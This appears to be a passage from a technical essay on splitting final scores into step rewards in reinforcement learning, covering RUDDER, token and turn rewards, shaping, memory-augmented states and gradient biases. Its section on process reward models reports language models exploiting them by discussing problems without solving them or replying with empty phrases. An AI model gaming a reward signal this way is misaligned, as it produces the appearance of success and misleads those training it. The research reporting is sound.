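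If the agent chooses A with probability p, the gap between the two averages is 3 − 5p on each visit, the same as for least squares. A learner that changed p gradually and updated the predictions as it went would therefore settle at p = 0.6 again. At that point the prediction is 3.8 and stays there whichever room the agent visits first.

RUDDER's first theorem still holds here, and p = 0.6 gives the highest total reward. But judging actions by their immediate rewards relies on the third theorem, which requires the state to record the first visit.

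### Rewards for tokens

A language model's state records its history, since it includes all the text so far. Developers often train such models against a reward model, a second network that learns from human comparisons to give a finished answer a single score. *RED* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) also uses this reward model to score the unfinished answer after each token. A token's reward is the score after adding it minus the score before.

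The RED paper gives the example question "Was Walt Disney the original creator of Mickey Mouse?" The model answers yes in a full sentence, and the reward model scores the answer 0.8. Standard training assigns the whole 0.8 to the marker that ends the answer. RED gives the largest share to the word "Yes", which answers most of the question, and smaller positive or negative rewards to the other tokens.

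The token rewards add up to the score of the full answer minus the score of the prompt alone. The prompt's score is the same for every answer to that prompt, so subtracting it doesn't change which answer is best. RED can also mix its token rewards with the usual reward at the end, and this mixture subtracts only a fraction of the prompt's score.

Each token reward is the difference between two scores, and the text so far and the next token determine both. The rewards therefore satisfy the Markov property, although Li and colleagues say they violate it because they depend on the previous state. A Markov learner can use these rewards safely, at least without discounting. They equal the end-of-answer reward plus potential-based shaping, with the reward model's output as the potential.

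A reward model's scores for partial answers may not be good predictions of the final score. RUDDER trains its network to predict the final score at every step, while a typical reward model learns only from complete answers. It may give half a sentence a low score just because it is unfinished, and the token that completes the sentence would then get an undeservedly large reward. The rewards would still add up to the right total, but some would go to the wrong tokens. In question-answering tests, RED nevertheless did better than the end-only reward with all three language models tested. A rival method that split the score according to the reward model's internal attention weights did worse than the end-only reward, so preserving the total does not by itself ensure an improvement.

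### Rewards for conversation turns

In *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) assign rewards to whole turns of a conversation and replace the learned prediction with a check. In one scenario, Maya asks her colleague Leo for help with a client pitch. Leo should review her slides if she can attend and present in her place if she can't, but he doesn't know at first whether she can attend.

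Their method, Paired-Credit Policy Optimization (PaCPO), runs the conversation in both versions of the scenario. After each turn it asks the agent, outside the conversation, what plan it would record if the conversation ended there. A program checks each plan against both versions. The potential after a turn is

Φ = 0.25 × (the plan fits its own version) + 0.10 × (paired credit)

The paired credit is 1 if the plan fits its own version and the plan from the other version doesn't, −1 if only the plan from the other version fits, and 0 if both or neither fit. It counts only after the agent has had access to the deciding fact in both conversations. The reward for each turn is the change in Φ, plus the final reward on the last turn. Φ is zero at the start and the end.

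Suppose Leo first plans to present in both versions. In the version where Maya can attend, this plan is wrong, so the potential is 0. When she tells him she can attend, he switches to reviewing her slides, and that turn earns 0.35. The last turn then earns 0.65 if the conversation ends with the full reward of 1, or −0.35 if it ends with 0, which cancels the earlier credit. In the version where she can't attend, Leo's first plan is right by luck, so it earns 0.25 immediately, and the turn where he learns that she can't attend earns only 0.10.

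The potential is a rough guide rather than a real prediction of the score. It never exceeds 0.35, so most of the reward for a successful conversation still arrives at the end. After training on the same number of conversations, Qwen3-8B reached a working plan that the conversation supported on 28.3% of 240 test tasks with PaCPO, 26.3% with GRPO and 25.0% with PPO, up from 20.4% before training. Shuffling PaCPO's credit among the turns lowered its result to 26.3%. This is the most direct test of whether the timing of the rewards matters, but the difference is only five tasks, which could easily be chance.

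### Cancelling history-dependent rewards later

PaCPO's potential depends on the conversation so far and on a second conversation running in parallel, but Ng and colleagues' proof covers only potentials that depend on the state. Forbes and colleagues extend the proof to extra rewards that depend on the history in almost any way. They focus mainly on exploration bonuses, which reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar situations. A simple bonus gives 1 for the first visit to a place in an episode, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on. An agent may then put off reaching its goal to collect more bonuses.

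Their first method, Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation (PBIM), pays the bonuses as usual and deducts all of them at the last step. A more general version, Generalized Reward Matching (GRM), can deduct each bonus at any later step, or in parts over several steps, as long as it deducts the whole bonus exactly once and never before the agent has earned it. Here are both with bonuses of 3, 1 and 2 and no discounting:

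| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonuses alone | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Deducted at the end | 3 | 1 | 2 | −6 | 0 |
| Deducted one step later | 3 | −2 | 1 | −2 | 0 |

The deductions also leave each individual decision unchanged. After two steps, the agent has collected bonuses of 4. PBIM later deducts these and any new bonuses in full, so the extra rewards from here on add up to −4 whatever the agent does. Because this total is the same for every action, it doesn't affect how the actions compare.

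This argument holds only if each bonus depends solely on what the agent has done so far. Forbes and colleagues call such a bonus "future-agnostic", which matches our definition of causal. If a later action could raise the bonus for step 1, it would also raise the final deduction. A learner that counts only the rewards after that action would count the larger deduction but not the larger bonus, and would wrongly avoid the action.

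Forbes and colleagues also loosen Grześ's requirement that the final potential be zero. They require only that the agent's next action make no difference, on average, to the result of combining the final potential with the current one. PBIM uses the final potential to make the deduction. Forbes and colleagues prove that every potential-based reward that meets their condition can be written as bonuses with later deductions.

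Since the bonuses always cancel out by the end of the episode, they can help only until the agent learns to account for this. PBIM relies on agents being slow to connect an action to a distant reward, the same weakness that RUDDER tries to remove. The agent follows the bonuses early in training and gradually learns to ignore them where they conflict with its goal. A large deduction at the end can also teach the agent that the last part of an episode is bad, so Forbes and colleagues offer a version that first subtracts the average bonus from each one.

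They tested these methods in a small gridworld where the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. With their largest bonus, the agent took an average of 62 steps per episode when the bonuses were never deducted. Deducting them at the end of the episode reduced this to 51 steps, and deducting each bonus ten steps after it was given reduced it to 38, in both cases after subtracting the average bonus. Without that subtraction, the agent with the deduction at the end never learned the task, and neither did an agent with no bonuses.

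With discounting, a deduction has to grow with every step of delay to cancel the original bonus. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) found this unworkable in very long episodes. Their method instead adjusts each bonus immediately, using separate estimates of the real reward to come and the bonuses to come. If an action looks worse than the agent's usual behavior on the real reward alone, the method lowers its bonus just enough that it still looks worse overall. If the action looks at least as good, the method raises its bonus where necessary to keep it so. Bonuses can still favor some actions over others, provided they don't make a bad action attractive. The proof assumes accurate estimates, which a learner doesn't have early in training, and the version that performed best in the video game Montezuma's Revenge phased the adjustments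 in gradually.

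## Adding memory to the state when the score is not a sum

In the two rooms, even exact predictions didn't help a learner that had no record of its first visit. The same problem arises whenever steps matter only in combination.

### Choices that matter only in combination

A cook has two chances to salt a soup. The soup scores 1 if the cook takes exactly one of them, and 0 if it ends up bland or too salty.

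| Salt at first chance? | Salt at second chance? | Score | Best additive prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 | 0.5 |
| No | Yes | 1 | 0.5 |
| Yes | No | 1 | 0.5 |
| Yes | Yes | 0 | 0.5 |

If the cook decides by coin toss, salting at the first chance leads to an average score of 0.5, and so does not salting. The same is true at the second chance. A least-squares fit that adds up one reward per decision therefore predicts 0.5 for every soup. More data won't help, because neither decision changes the average score on its own.

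*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) uses an example with the same structure to show that the problem lies in the form of the reward. Whatever reward we assign to each decision, the two good soups together earn the same total as the two bad ones, because each pair contains one "yes" and one "no" at each chance. So if both good soups earn the highest possible total, both bad soups must earn it too.

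A reward can still make one of the good plans best, for example by favoring salting at the first chance and not salting at the second. A learner that can tell the two chances apart may even find such a reward by accident. If it salts 60% of the time at the first chance, then not salting at the second scores 0.6 on average and salting scores 0.4. So it learns not to salt at the second chance, and salting at the first is then clearly better.

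This doesn't work for the agent in the two rooms, because both visits look the same to it. Any reward it can learn consists of two numbers, a for visiting A and b for visiting B. The totals are 2a for AA, 2b for BB and a + b for one visit to each, which is always halfway between the other two. The best trajectories, which visit both rooms, can therefore at most tie for the highest total. The earlier splits gave very different rewards on individual trajectories, and some clearly rewarded switching rooms. But a Markov learner averaged those rewards into a and b, and after random play a was always larger.

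Abel and colleagues give another example, in which an agent on a grid should always move in the same direction, whichever it picks. No reward based only on its position and move can make the four policies that do this better than all the others. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) discusses these counterexamples and suggests constructing a different state as a remedy.

### Remembering one room

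Suppose the agent in the two rooms remembers which room it has visited. We can then pay it the change in the running score:

| Memory | Reward for A | Reward for B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 3 | 2 |
| A | 0 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 0 |

Q-learning now works. After a visit to A, going on to B is worth 2 and staying is worth nothing, so starting with A is worth 3 + 2 = 5. Starting with B is worth 2 + 3 = 5. The learner visits both rooms in either order and scores 5. The rewards are causal and sum-preserving, and require no fitting or prediction.

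The agent needed only one bit of memory to act well, but these rewards need a memory with three possible values. If the agent remembered only that it hadn't yet visited A, a visit to B could be its first, worth 2, or its second, worth 0.

The memory is essential here. Without it, the same rewards would average 2.25 for A and 1.5 for B under random play, and the learner would again choose A twice. With the memory, Q-learning would reach 5 even if the whole score came at the end. Using the change in the running score as the reward at each step only delivers the rewards earlier.

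### Running scores in general

Nägele and colleagues turn this into a general method. Suppose the environment produces a number x_t at each step, such as a day's gain, and the designer wants to maximise some function f of the whole list. The method adds a memory h_t to the state, updates it from each new number, and pays

r_t = f(x_0, …, x_t) − f(x_0, …, x_{t−1})

The memory only needs to hold enough to calculate this difference. If f is the maximum, the memory holds the largest number so far. The numbers 2, 5, 3 and 7 then give rewards of 2, 3, 0 and 2, which add up to the maximum, 7.

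For the Sharpe ratio, the memory holds the mean gain, the mean squared gain and the number of gains. Subtracting the squared mean from the mean square gives the variance, whose square root is the standard deviation. The 8% gain in the earlier example now earns −0.64 when it follows gains of 1% and 3%, and 1.80 when it follows gains of 7% and 9%. (The ratio is undefined after a single gain, so the payments have to start with the second.)

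Nägele and colleagues prove that, for every policy, the average total of these rewards equals the average of f. Any standard learner can therefore maximise f with its usual guarantees.

A two-step problem in which the score is the smaller of two numbers shows why an agent can need memory. The first number is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The agent then chooses between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble worth 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 otherwise. After a 1, it should gamble, because that gives an average score of 0.7 instead of 0. After a −1, it should play safe, because gambling can't raise the score above −1 but could lower it to −2. An agent that remembers the first number can therefore average −0.15, while an earlier method without memory always plays safe and averages −0.5. Memory accounts for only 0.05 of this gap, since always gambling needs no memory and averages −0.2. The rest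 arises because the earlier method was designed for environments without randomness and misjudged the gamble.

In their most practical test, an agent divided money among 11 sectors of the US stock market, using data from 2006 to 2021. In each of ten rounds, they trained agents on five years of data, chose the one that did best on the following year and tested it on the year after that. They compared the exact Sharpe ratio with a standard approximation that gives a reward at each step.

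| Average Sharpe ratio | Exact | Approximation |
|---|---|---|
| Training years | 13.33 | 10.51 |
| Selection year | 1.35 | 1.43 |
| Test year | 0.51 | 0.53 |

The exact rewards worked as intended in the training years, but their advantage disappeared in new years. Nägele and colleagues attributed this to overfitting. Both agents had fitted the details of the past market so closely that a better objective made little difference.

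The method was more useful in searches where only the best result matters. Suppose a search starts at a cost of 10 and moves to 12, then 6, then 9. Rewarding every change in cost gives −2, 6 and −3, a total of only 1. If only the lowest cost found matters, the memory holds the gap between the current cost and the lowest so far, and the rewards are 0, 4 and 0. The agent is then not penalized for passing through a worse state on the way to a better one. On a task of simplifying diagrams of quantum processes, a learner rewarded for every change needed about twice as many training steps to reach its best performance as one given the new rewards. In searches of many hundreds of steps, however, learning with the new rewards was slow at first, possibly because an untrained agent mostly raises the cost and so almost always gets zero.

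### Changing how rewards combine

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Reward Aggregation*, leave the rewards and the state alone, and change how the learner combines the rewards still to come. An ordinary learner estimates the value of a state as

r + γ × (value of the next state)

To maximise the largest reward, Tang and colleagues replace this with

max(r, γ × (value of the next state))

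Some scores require the learner to predict more than one quantity. For the mean, it predicts the number of remaining rewards and their sum, then divides the sum by the number. If it also predicts the sum of their squares, it can compute the variance and the Sharpe ratio.

The rule for combining rewards into a score can change behavior a great deal. In a simulated moon landing, a lander trained to maximize the usual sum landed smoothly, and one trained to maximize the smallest reward descended cautiously. A lander trained to maximize the sum minus the variance stayed in the air until the episode ended. Landing brings a large reward and crashing brings a large penalty, and either one raises the variance, so the lander avoided both.

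On the same stock market task, Tang and colleagues report a test Sharpe ratio of 1.12 for their method, 0.48 for Nägele and colleagues' method, and 0.29 for the approximation. Results varied widely across the five runs of each method, with standard deviations of 0.92 for the first and 0.79 for the second. The first method's lead of 0.64 over the second is only about 1.2 standard errors, so it could easily be due to chance.

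Looking only at future rewards can also lead to bad choices when outcomes are random. In the two-step problem, a learner that compares actions by the smallest reward it expects from then on always gambles, whatever the first number was, and averages −0.2. Without randomness, the action with the best future minimum would also give the best overall minimum. Tang and colleagues leave much of the random case for future work. In the two rooms, a new rule could give every trajectory the right score, but the agent would still see the same thing on both visits, so it couldn't deliberately choose differently.

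### Scoring a chain of reasoning by its weakest step

The minimum is a natural score for mathematical reasoning, where one wrong step can ruin an argument. A process reward model is a network that scores each step of a language model's answer. Developers who use one to pick the best of several answers usually rank the answers by their lowest step scores. Standard training algorithms, however, add the step scores up. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop Summation* that this mismatch is the main reason language models learn to exploit process reward models.

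Suppose an answer has four steps and the third is wrong. Leaving out baselines, the two methods give each step these weights in the policy gradient:

| Step | Step score | Weight with the sum | Weight with the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.6 | −0.6 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | −0.6 |
| 3 | −0.6 | −0.1 | −0.6 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Training on the sum makes the first two steps more likely, even though they led to a wrong answer. In Cheng and colleagues' example, the early steps only discussed how to approach the problem. These steps reliably scored well, while attempts at a solution risked a low score, so the model learned to discuss problems without solving them.

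Cheng and colleagues' method multiplies each step score c by a weight proportional to exp(−c/T), with the weights adding up to one. With T at 0.1, nearly all the weight goes to the worst step, so the rewards add up to roughly the minimum. These rewards aren't causal, because a worse step later would take most of the weight. Rewarding each step with the change in the running minimum would be causal and give the same total, with rewards of 0.9, −0.1, −1.4 and 0. Neither version needs added memory, because a language model's state already contains all the earlier steps.

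They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, and averaged its results over five benchmarks:

| Training reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 39.5 |
| Sum of step scores | About 30 |
| Correct final answers | 48.3 |
| Minimum step score | 49.3 |
| Minimum step score, plus correct answers for 10% of problems | 53.3 |

With the sum, training collapsed after 25 updates. Cheng and colleagues describe the minimum as a better way to assign credit, but it also changes what the model is trained to maximise. The comparison therefore shows that the sum was the wrong score for this task, but is weaker evidence about how to split a given score. The model also learned to exploit the minimum. After about 270 updates without any correct answers to check against, it began to reply with irrelevant phrases such as "Thank you." or with nothing. The process reward model scored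 these replies highly because it couldn't detect that no solution would follow.

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) scores the argument up to each step instead of scoring each step separately. Once a step is wrong, the argument counts as wrong from then on. Its label can therefore change only once, from right to wrong, and that change marks the first error.

### Automata and temporal logic

Designers can often describe a goal as events that should happen in a certain order. An automaton keeps track of such a goal with a fixed set of states, and moves from one state to another when a relevant event occurs. Camacho and colleagues write goals in linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "eventually" and "until", and translate them into automata. For the robot that earns 100 points if someone takes their medicine after lunch, the automaton is:

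| State | What has happened | Event that changes the state |
|---|---|---|
| q0 | Neither lunch nor medicine | Lunch leads to q1 |
| q1 | Lunch | Medicine leads to q2 |
| q2 | Lunch, then medicine | None |

If lunch and medicine happen at the same step, the automaton moves straight from q0 to q2. If the person takes the medicine before lunch, the automaton has no valid move and the robot can't earn the points. Adding the automaton's state to the robot's state makes the reward Markov, because the reward then depends only on the automaton reaching q2.

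The reward may still come late, so Camacho and colleagues add potential-based shaping. They give the three states potentials of 0, 50 and 100. Without discounting, the robot then receives 50 when the person eats lunch, another 50 plus the real reward of 100 when the person takes the medicine, and −100 when the episode ends. The total is still 100. If the person eats lunch but never takes the medicine, the robot receives 50 and loses it when the episode ends.

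They tested shaping with planners that had a model of the environment. In one task, the planner had to schedule 16 courses so that students passed each course's prerequisites before taking it. None of the five planners managed this in any of 30 runs without shaping, but all five did in every run with it. The automaton had made it possible to express the goal, but without shaping the planners couldn't search far enough ahead to find the reward.

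An agent can also learn the automaton. *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models* (Rens, Raskin and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent exploring a world with a hidden treasure. If it gets a map, hires a guide, finds the treasure and sells it to a jeweller, it earns 10, 70, 95 and 180 respectively. If it goes from the map to the jeweller and then to the treasure, it earns 10, 0 and 0. A learning algorithm selects sequences of events, and the agent tries to carry them out to find out what rewards follow. Once the agent has an automaton consistent with the rewards it has seen, it uses that automaton to choose its actions. If a later reward contradicts the automaton, the agent goes back to testing sequences.

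The number of questions grows only polynomially with the size of the automaton. But Rens and colleagues assume that the agent knows how its actions change the environment and sees a reward at every step. If the agent received only a score at the end, it would have to work out which event changed the automaton's state.

### Learning a memory from scored trajectories

*Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to learn both the memory and the rewards from final scores. An LSTM reads each trajectory and assigns every step a reward based on the LSTM's hidden state, which carries information from one step to the next. Training fits the sum of these rewards to the score, as in ordinary least squares.

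The trained network then gives the agent a reward and its current hidden state at every step, and the agent treats the hidden state as part of its observation. Diaster also learned rewards that depended on the history, but it averaged over the history before passing the rewards to the learner.

In one task, the agent sees only its position, and a treasure is worth something only if the agent has already collected a key. On new trajectories, a reward model without memory predicted the total score with an average squared error of 7.76, while three LSTM versions had errors between 0.36 and 0.49. The LSTM that predicted the total most accurately still split it badly into step rewards. It learned to predict only the total, and calculated step rewards afterwards from the changes in its prediction. Its errors on individual rewards averaged 0.010, about the same as the 0.011 of the model without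 memory. The other two versions learned step rewards directly and had average errors of 0.002 and 0.001.

Early and colleagues then trained agents on five tasks. Agents given the true rewards but no hidden state did poorly, while agents given both did much better. Both groups had correct rewards, so the difference came from memory. Agents trained with the best learned model did nearly as well as those given the true rewards and hidden state on most tasks, and better on two. In one of these two, a lander had to spend 50 steps on its pad, then take off and hover. Early and colleagues suggest that the learned hidden state was easier for the agent to use than the true one.

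All the scores came from a program, so the experiments don't show how well the method works with human judgments. The best model tolerated some noise. It stayed more accurate than the model without memory was on clean data until Early and colleagues had swapped at least 30% of the scores between trajectories. They also knew in advance that two numbers were enough to store the relevant history, and limited the hidden state to that size. A designer with a new task wouldn't usually know this.

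### Goals that need more than memory

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, identify three kinds of goal that rewards based on the current state and action usually can't express. They count a goal as expressed only if the reward ranks all policies correctly, so making the right policy best is not enough. They require this because learners rarely find the best policy in a complex environment, which makes the ranking of the others matter.

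Caution about risk is one reason a score may not be a sum. Suppose a designer prefers a certain total of 5 to a coin toss between 11 and 0. The toss averages 5.5, so a learner that maximises the expected total takes it. Maximising the expected square root of the total would favour the certain option, which scores 2.24 against 1.66 for the toss. But Skalse and Abate prove that, with a discount factor of at least 0.5, no other Markov reward can produce a return equal to that square root. The reason is that if two Markov rewards rank all conceivable trajectories the same way, their returns can differ only by a positive scaling factor and an added constant.

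We can solve this problem by including the total reward so far, G, in the state. If there is no discounting, we can then replace each reward r with √(G + r) − √G. A reward of 5 becomes 2.24 when G is 0 and 0.25 when G is 100. Skalse and Abate note that the obstacle can disappear when each state has only one path leading to it, which a complete memory would ensure.

Adding memory to the state doesn't always help when a goal combines several averages. Suppose an agent can serve one of two customers in each run, and the designer wants to maximise the average service that the worse-served customer receives. The agent should serve each customer half the time, but only a score that covers several runs can make it prefer an even mix, as with DReST's random choice of run length. Skalse and Abate prove that a Markov reward can express a goal with several objectives only if the goal amounts to a weighted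 sum of the objectives' rewards.

The last kind of goal concerns what the agent could do. For example, an agent told to always be able to return to its starting point never has to go back. In a known environment, a designer can list the states the agent can't return from and penalise them, but the list changes with the environment. For such goals, the designer needs a model of what is possible because a record of what has happened is not enough.

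### When the memory gets too large

The designer has to know which parts of the history matter, unless the agent learns its own memory. Storing the whole history removes this requirement, and Nägele and colleagues show that it always works in principle, but the memory then grows with every step. Abel and colleagues doubt that rewards based on the full history are a reasonable target for learning, because the number of possible histories grows so quickly.

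Even a well-chosen memory can become too large. With 20 rooms instead of two, each worth something only on the first visit, the agent has to remember which rooms it has visited, and there are 2^20, or about a million, combinations. Automata have the same problem, since ten separate goals with three states each produce 3^10, or 59,049, combined states. Translating temporal logic into an automaton can be worse still. Camacho and colleagues give a worst case that is double-exponential in the length of the formula. For example, 2^(2^n) is 16 when n is 2 and more than four billion when n is 5.

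Some scores have no short summary. Tang and colleagues point out that no memory of fixed size can track the exact median of a growing list of rewards. For running-score rewards, two histories can share a memory only if every continuation would change the score by the same amount after both. If a score gives an unrelated number to every sequence of 20 yes-or-no choices, probably no two histories meet this condition. Before the last choice, the memory would have to distinguish 524,288 histories, and the learner could learn nothing about one from experience with another. A smaller memory would have to merge histories that require different actions, and the learner would again average over them, as it did in the two rooms.

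## Whether the learner still maximises the original score

RUDDER's first theorem showed that a sum-preserving split leaves the best policies unchanged when γ is 1. Two splits with the same totals can still train different policies, because few learners use only the total. A policy gradient learner usually judges an action by the rewards that come after it, and Q-learning adds a reward from one episode to an estimate built from other episodes. The theorem therefore doesn't support the conclusion Arjona-Medina and colleagues draw from it, that "even non-optimal reward redistributions ensure correct learning".

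### Rewards that a later action can change

OpenAI's lesson on policy gradients drops the rewards that came before an action, because an action can't change what the agent has already earned. That reasoning holds for coins collected in a game, but not for shares of a final score, because actions taken after a step can still change the score and therefore that step's share.

We can work out what this costs. Recall that the exact gradient gives every action the whole score as its weight:

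∇J = E[ Σ_t ∇log π(a_t|s_t) · F ]

A sum-preserving split lets us write F as the rewards before step t plus the reward-to-go:

F = (r_1 + … + r_{t−1}) + G_t

A learner that uses only G_t therefore leaves out this term for each step:

E[ ∇log π(a_t|s_t) · (r_1 + … + r_{t−1}) ]

Suppose the earlier rewards don't depend on a_t. For any given history they are then a constant, and we can average the rest over the possible actions:

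Σ_a π(a|s_t) ∇log π(a|s_t) = Σ_a ∇π(a|s_t) = ∇1 = 0

If a_t does not affect the earlier rewards, the omitted term is zero, and leaving it out only removes noise. Otherwise, the term is generally not zero, and the learner ignores the part of the action's effect on the score that the split has recorded at earlier steps.

For the even split, the first t − 1 steps hold (t − 1)/T of the score, which leaves

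G_t = F × (T − t + 1)/T

In a ten-step episode, the first action gets the full weight F and the last gets a tenth of it.

This can reverse the direction of learning. Suppose an agent has two chances to press a button. Pressing at the first adds 2 to the score and pressing at the second subtracts 3, so F = 2a₁ − 3a₂, where each a is 1 for a press and 0 otherwise. The agent can't tell the two chances apart, so it presses with the same probability p at both. Its expected score is 2p − 3p = −p, so the best policy is never to press, which scores 0.

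| Chance | True slope in p | Weight under the even split | Slope in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | +2 | 1 | +2 |
| Second | −3 | 1/2 | −1.5 |
| Both | −1 | | +0.5 |

The slope that the learner follows in training is positive for every p, so it ends up always pressing the button and scores −1. This happens even though the step rewards add up to F on every trajectory. More data would only help the learner estimate the wrong slope more precisely.

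The two-room example avoids this error because swapping the visits doesn't change the score. Each visit contributes 3 − 5p, half of the true slope, so the even split gives 1.5 × (3 − 5p), which is still zero at p = 0.6. With the proportional split, if the learner counts later rewards as well as immediate ones, the slope in training is 5 − 7.5p, so p settles at 2/3 and the agent scores 3.78, just short of the maximum of 3.8.

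### When the error only slows learning

If all episodes have the same length and every step has its own parameters, the even split multiplies each step's gradient by a fixed positive number, so the learner still moves in a direction that increases the original score. With separate probabilities for the two chances to press the button, the slopes are +2 and −1.5, and the agent learns to press at the first chance and not at the second, which scores 2. However, the steps learn at different rates. In a hundred-step task, the gradient for the last step is a hundredth of its proper size.

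A neural network violates the second condition because it uses the same parameters at every step. A change to them that helps early in the episode may hurt later, and the even split gives too much weight to the early effect.

Episodes of varying length break the first condition. The factor (T − t + 1)/T is then not constant, because the action can affect T. Suppose an agent at its third step can stop and score 1, or continue to the tenth step and score 0.5. Stopping gives a reward-to-go of 1/3, while continuing gives 0.5 × 8/10 = 0.4. The agent therefore continues and gets half the score, even if the third step has its own parameters.

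### Full sums and causal splits

One fix is to weight every action by the sum of all the step rewards, including those before it. The learner then still maximises the original score F, provided the step rewards add up to F. But every action's weight is then F, so splitting the score has no effect on the gradient.

A causal split is more useful because later actions cannot change earlier rewards, so the learner can safely ignore the rewards that came before an action when updating that action's probability. Rewarding each step with the change in a running or predicted score produces a causal split. In the two rooms, the rewards are 3 then 0 for visiting A twice, and 3 then 2 for visiting A and then B, which gives the exact slope of 6 − 10p.

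Arjona-Medina and colleagues define causal splits in their appendix and recognise the danger in one special case. Look-ahead advice is a form of shaping whose potential depends on the action as well as the state, so the reward at one step depends on the action at the next. They warn that a learner can't use it directly to choose the current action. Forbes and colleagues note that the learner has to remove the effect of such a potential from its final Q estimates. For example, if two actions have true values of 5 and 4 and potentials of 3 and 0, training produces estimates of 2 and 4, which favour the wrong action. Adding the potentials back restores the true values.

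RUDDER can also measure contributions with integrated gradients or layer-wise relevance propagation instead of the change in the predicted score. Both alternatives use information from later in the episode. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prefer the change in the predicted score because the alternatives tend to produce noisier rewards. The derivation above is a further reason to prefer it, since with either alternative a learner that drops earlier rewards can be wrong on average as well as noisy.

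### Rewards from old data

Q-learning has a related problem with splits that aren't causal. In one two-step task, for example, the agent first makes a safe or a risky move, then a good or a bad one. The safe move scores 5 whatever follows. The risky move scores 6 if the second move is good and 0 if it is bad. The agent sees everything, and γ is 1. The best plan is the risky move followed by the good one.

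Suppose the data come from random play. Under the even split, a risky episode gives a reward of 3 at each step if the second move was good and 0 if it was bad. The risky move's own reward therefore averages 1.5. Q-learning adds the value of the best second move, which is 3, so the risky move's value is 4.5. The safe move's value is 2.5 + 2.5 = 5, so the learner chooses the safe move.

| First move | Even split | Paid at the end | Change in prediction |
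|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 2.5 + 2.5 = 5 | 0 + 5 = 5 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| Risky | 1.5 + 3 = 4.5 | 0 + 6 = 6 | −1 + 3 = 2 |

The estimate of 4.5 combines two inconsistent assumptions. The 3 assumes that the agent will make the good second move, but the 1.5 still includes the bad second moves of whoever collected the data. Paying at the end avoids this because the first reward is always zero. So does paying the change in the predicted score. The prediction starts at 4, rises to 5 after a safe move and falls to 3 after a risky one, and Q-learning correctly finds the risky move better by 1. (A learner that looked only at the immediate reward, as RUDDER's third theorem allows for the current policy, would compare +1 with −1 and still play safe at first.)

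Fresh data can correct the even split. If the agent makes the good second move with probability q, the risky move is worth 3q + 3, which exceeds 5 when q is above 2/3. The agent has to keep trying the risky move to learn this, and old data can delay the correction for a long time. Suppose its buffer holds 100 risky episodes from random play, and it now acts at random 10% of the time. It makes the risky move in only 5% of episodes, and then makes the good second move 95% of the time. It needs 59 new risky episodes to raise the share of good second moves among the buffer's risky episodes above 2/3, which takes about 1,200 episodes.

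A learner with a fixed dataset, such as a hospital's past records, can never make this correction. More records of the same kind would still give a value of 4.5. The designer has to change the split or give the whole score as a reward at the end.

Splits that change during training create another inconsistency. Suppose an episode with two steps scores 5. The network that splits the score at first assigned 5 to the first step and 0 to the second, but now assigns 0 and 5. If the buffer still holds the old reward for the first step while the learner has relearned the value of the second, the episode looks worth 10. Storing the score and recomputing both rewards whenever the learner uses the episode solves this. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that the classical guarantee covers only fixed potentials, while many current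 methods keep changing theirs. How fast a reward can change before the learner becomes unstable is still an open question.

### When the critic lacks the history

Giving the whole reward at the end is safe in the risky-move example only because the agent observes its first move. *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Delayed Rewards* (Han, Ren and colleagues, 2021) studies tasks in which a reward arrives once every few steps and may depend on all the steps since the last one. An ordinary critic takes only the current state and action as input, so it averages over the different histories that led there. The mix of histories depends on which policies filled the replay buffer.

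Collecting new data doesn't always fix this. Han and colleagues describe a learner that already has the best policy and uses it to collect new data. When the learner fits its critic to that data, the resulting values are misleading and lead it to a worse policy. Convergence doesn't guarantee correct values either. *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation for Non-Markov Processes* (2026) proves that TD learning can converge when the data have hidden history, but it converges to values for an artificial Markov process that reflects the data's long-run behavior.

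Han and colleagues' remedy is to give the critic every step since the last reward, but give the policy only the current state and the number of steps since that reward. This works if the past can change how much each continuation is worth but never which of two continuations is better. They prove that, under this condition, the critic's values are correct for any data that cover all possible histories, and that each round of improvement produces a policy at least as good as the last.

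The button task meets the condition, since pressing at the second chance lowers the score by 3 whatever happened at the first. The two-room task doesn't, because the better second visit is to whichever room wasn't visited first. If a policy must act differently in two situations but can't distinguish them, no critic can fix that.

### Episodes of different lengths

A simpler mistake is to give the whole score F as the reward at every step. The step rewards then add up to F times the number of steps, instead of F. An agent that scores 0.6 over ten steps receives a total of 6, more than the 5 received by an agent that scores 1 over five steps. If scores are negative, the agent learns to finish early. Gangwani and colleagues' replay-buffer method stores the full episode score with every step, so its rewards favor longer episodes when scores are positive and lengths vary.

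Dividing the score F by the trajectory length T solves the problem when F/T is used as the reward for each step, but creates a new one when F/T is used as a gradient weight. The formula for ∇J holds for any number we attach to a trajectory, so weighting every action by F/T gives exactly the gradient of the average of F/T, and the learner maximises the score per step instead of the original score.

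| What each step receives | What a policy gradient with full sums maximises | Five steps, F = 1 | Ten steps, F = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F as a weight | F | 1 | 0.6 |
| F/T as a weight | F/T | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| F/T as a reward | F | 1 | 0.6 |
| F as a reward | T × F | 5 | 6 |

Ranking trajectories by score per step happens to give the correct result here. But it would also put a score of 0.6 over five steps (0.12 per step) above a score of 1 over ten steps (0.1 per step).

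The first version of GRPO does not maximise the original score, because it divides each answer's total by its number of tokens. In 2025, *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* identified the resulting bias toward short correct answers and long incorrect ones.

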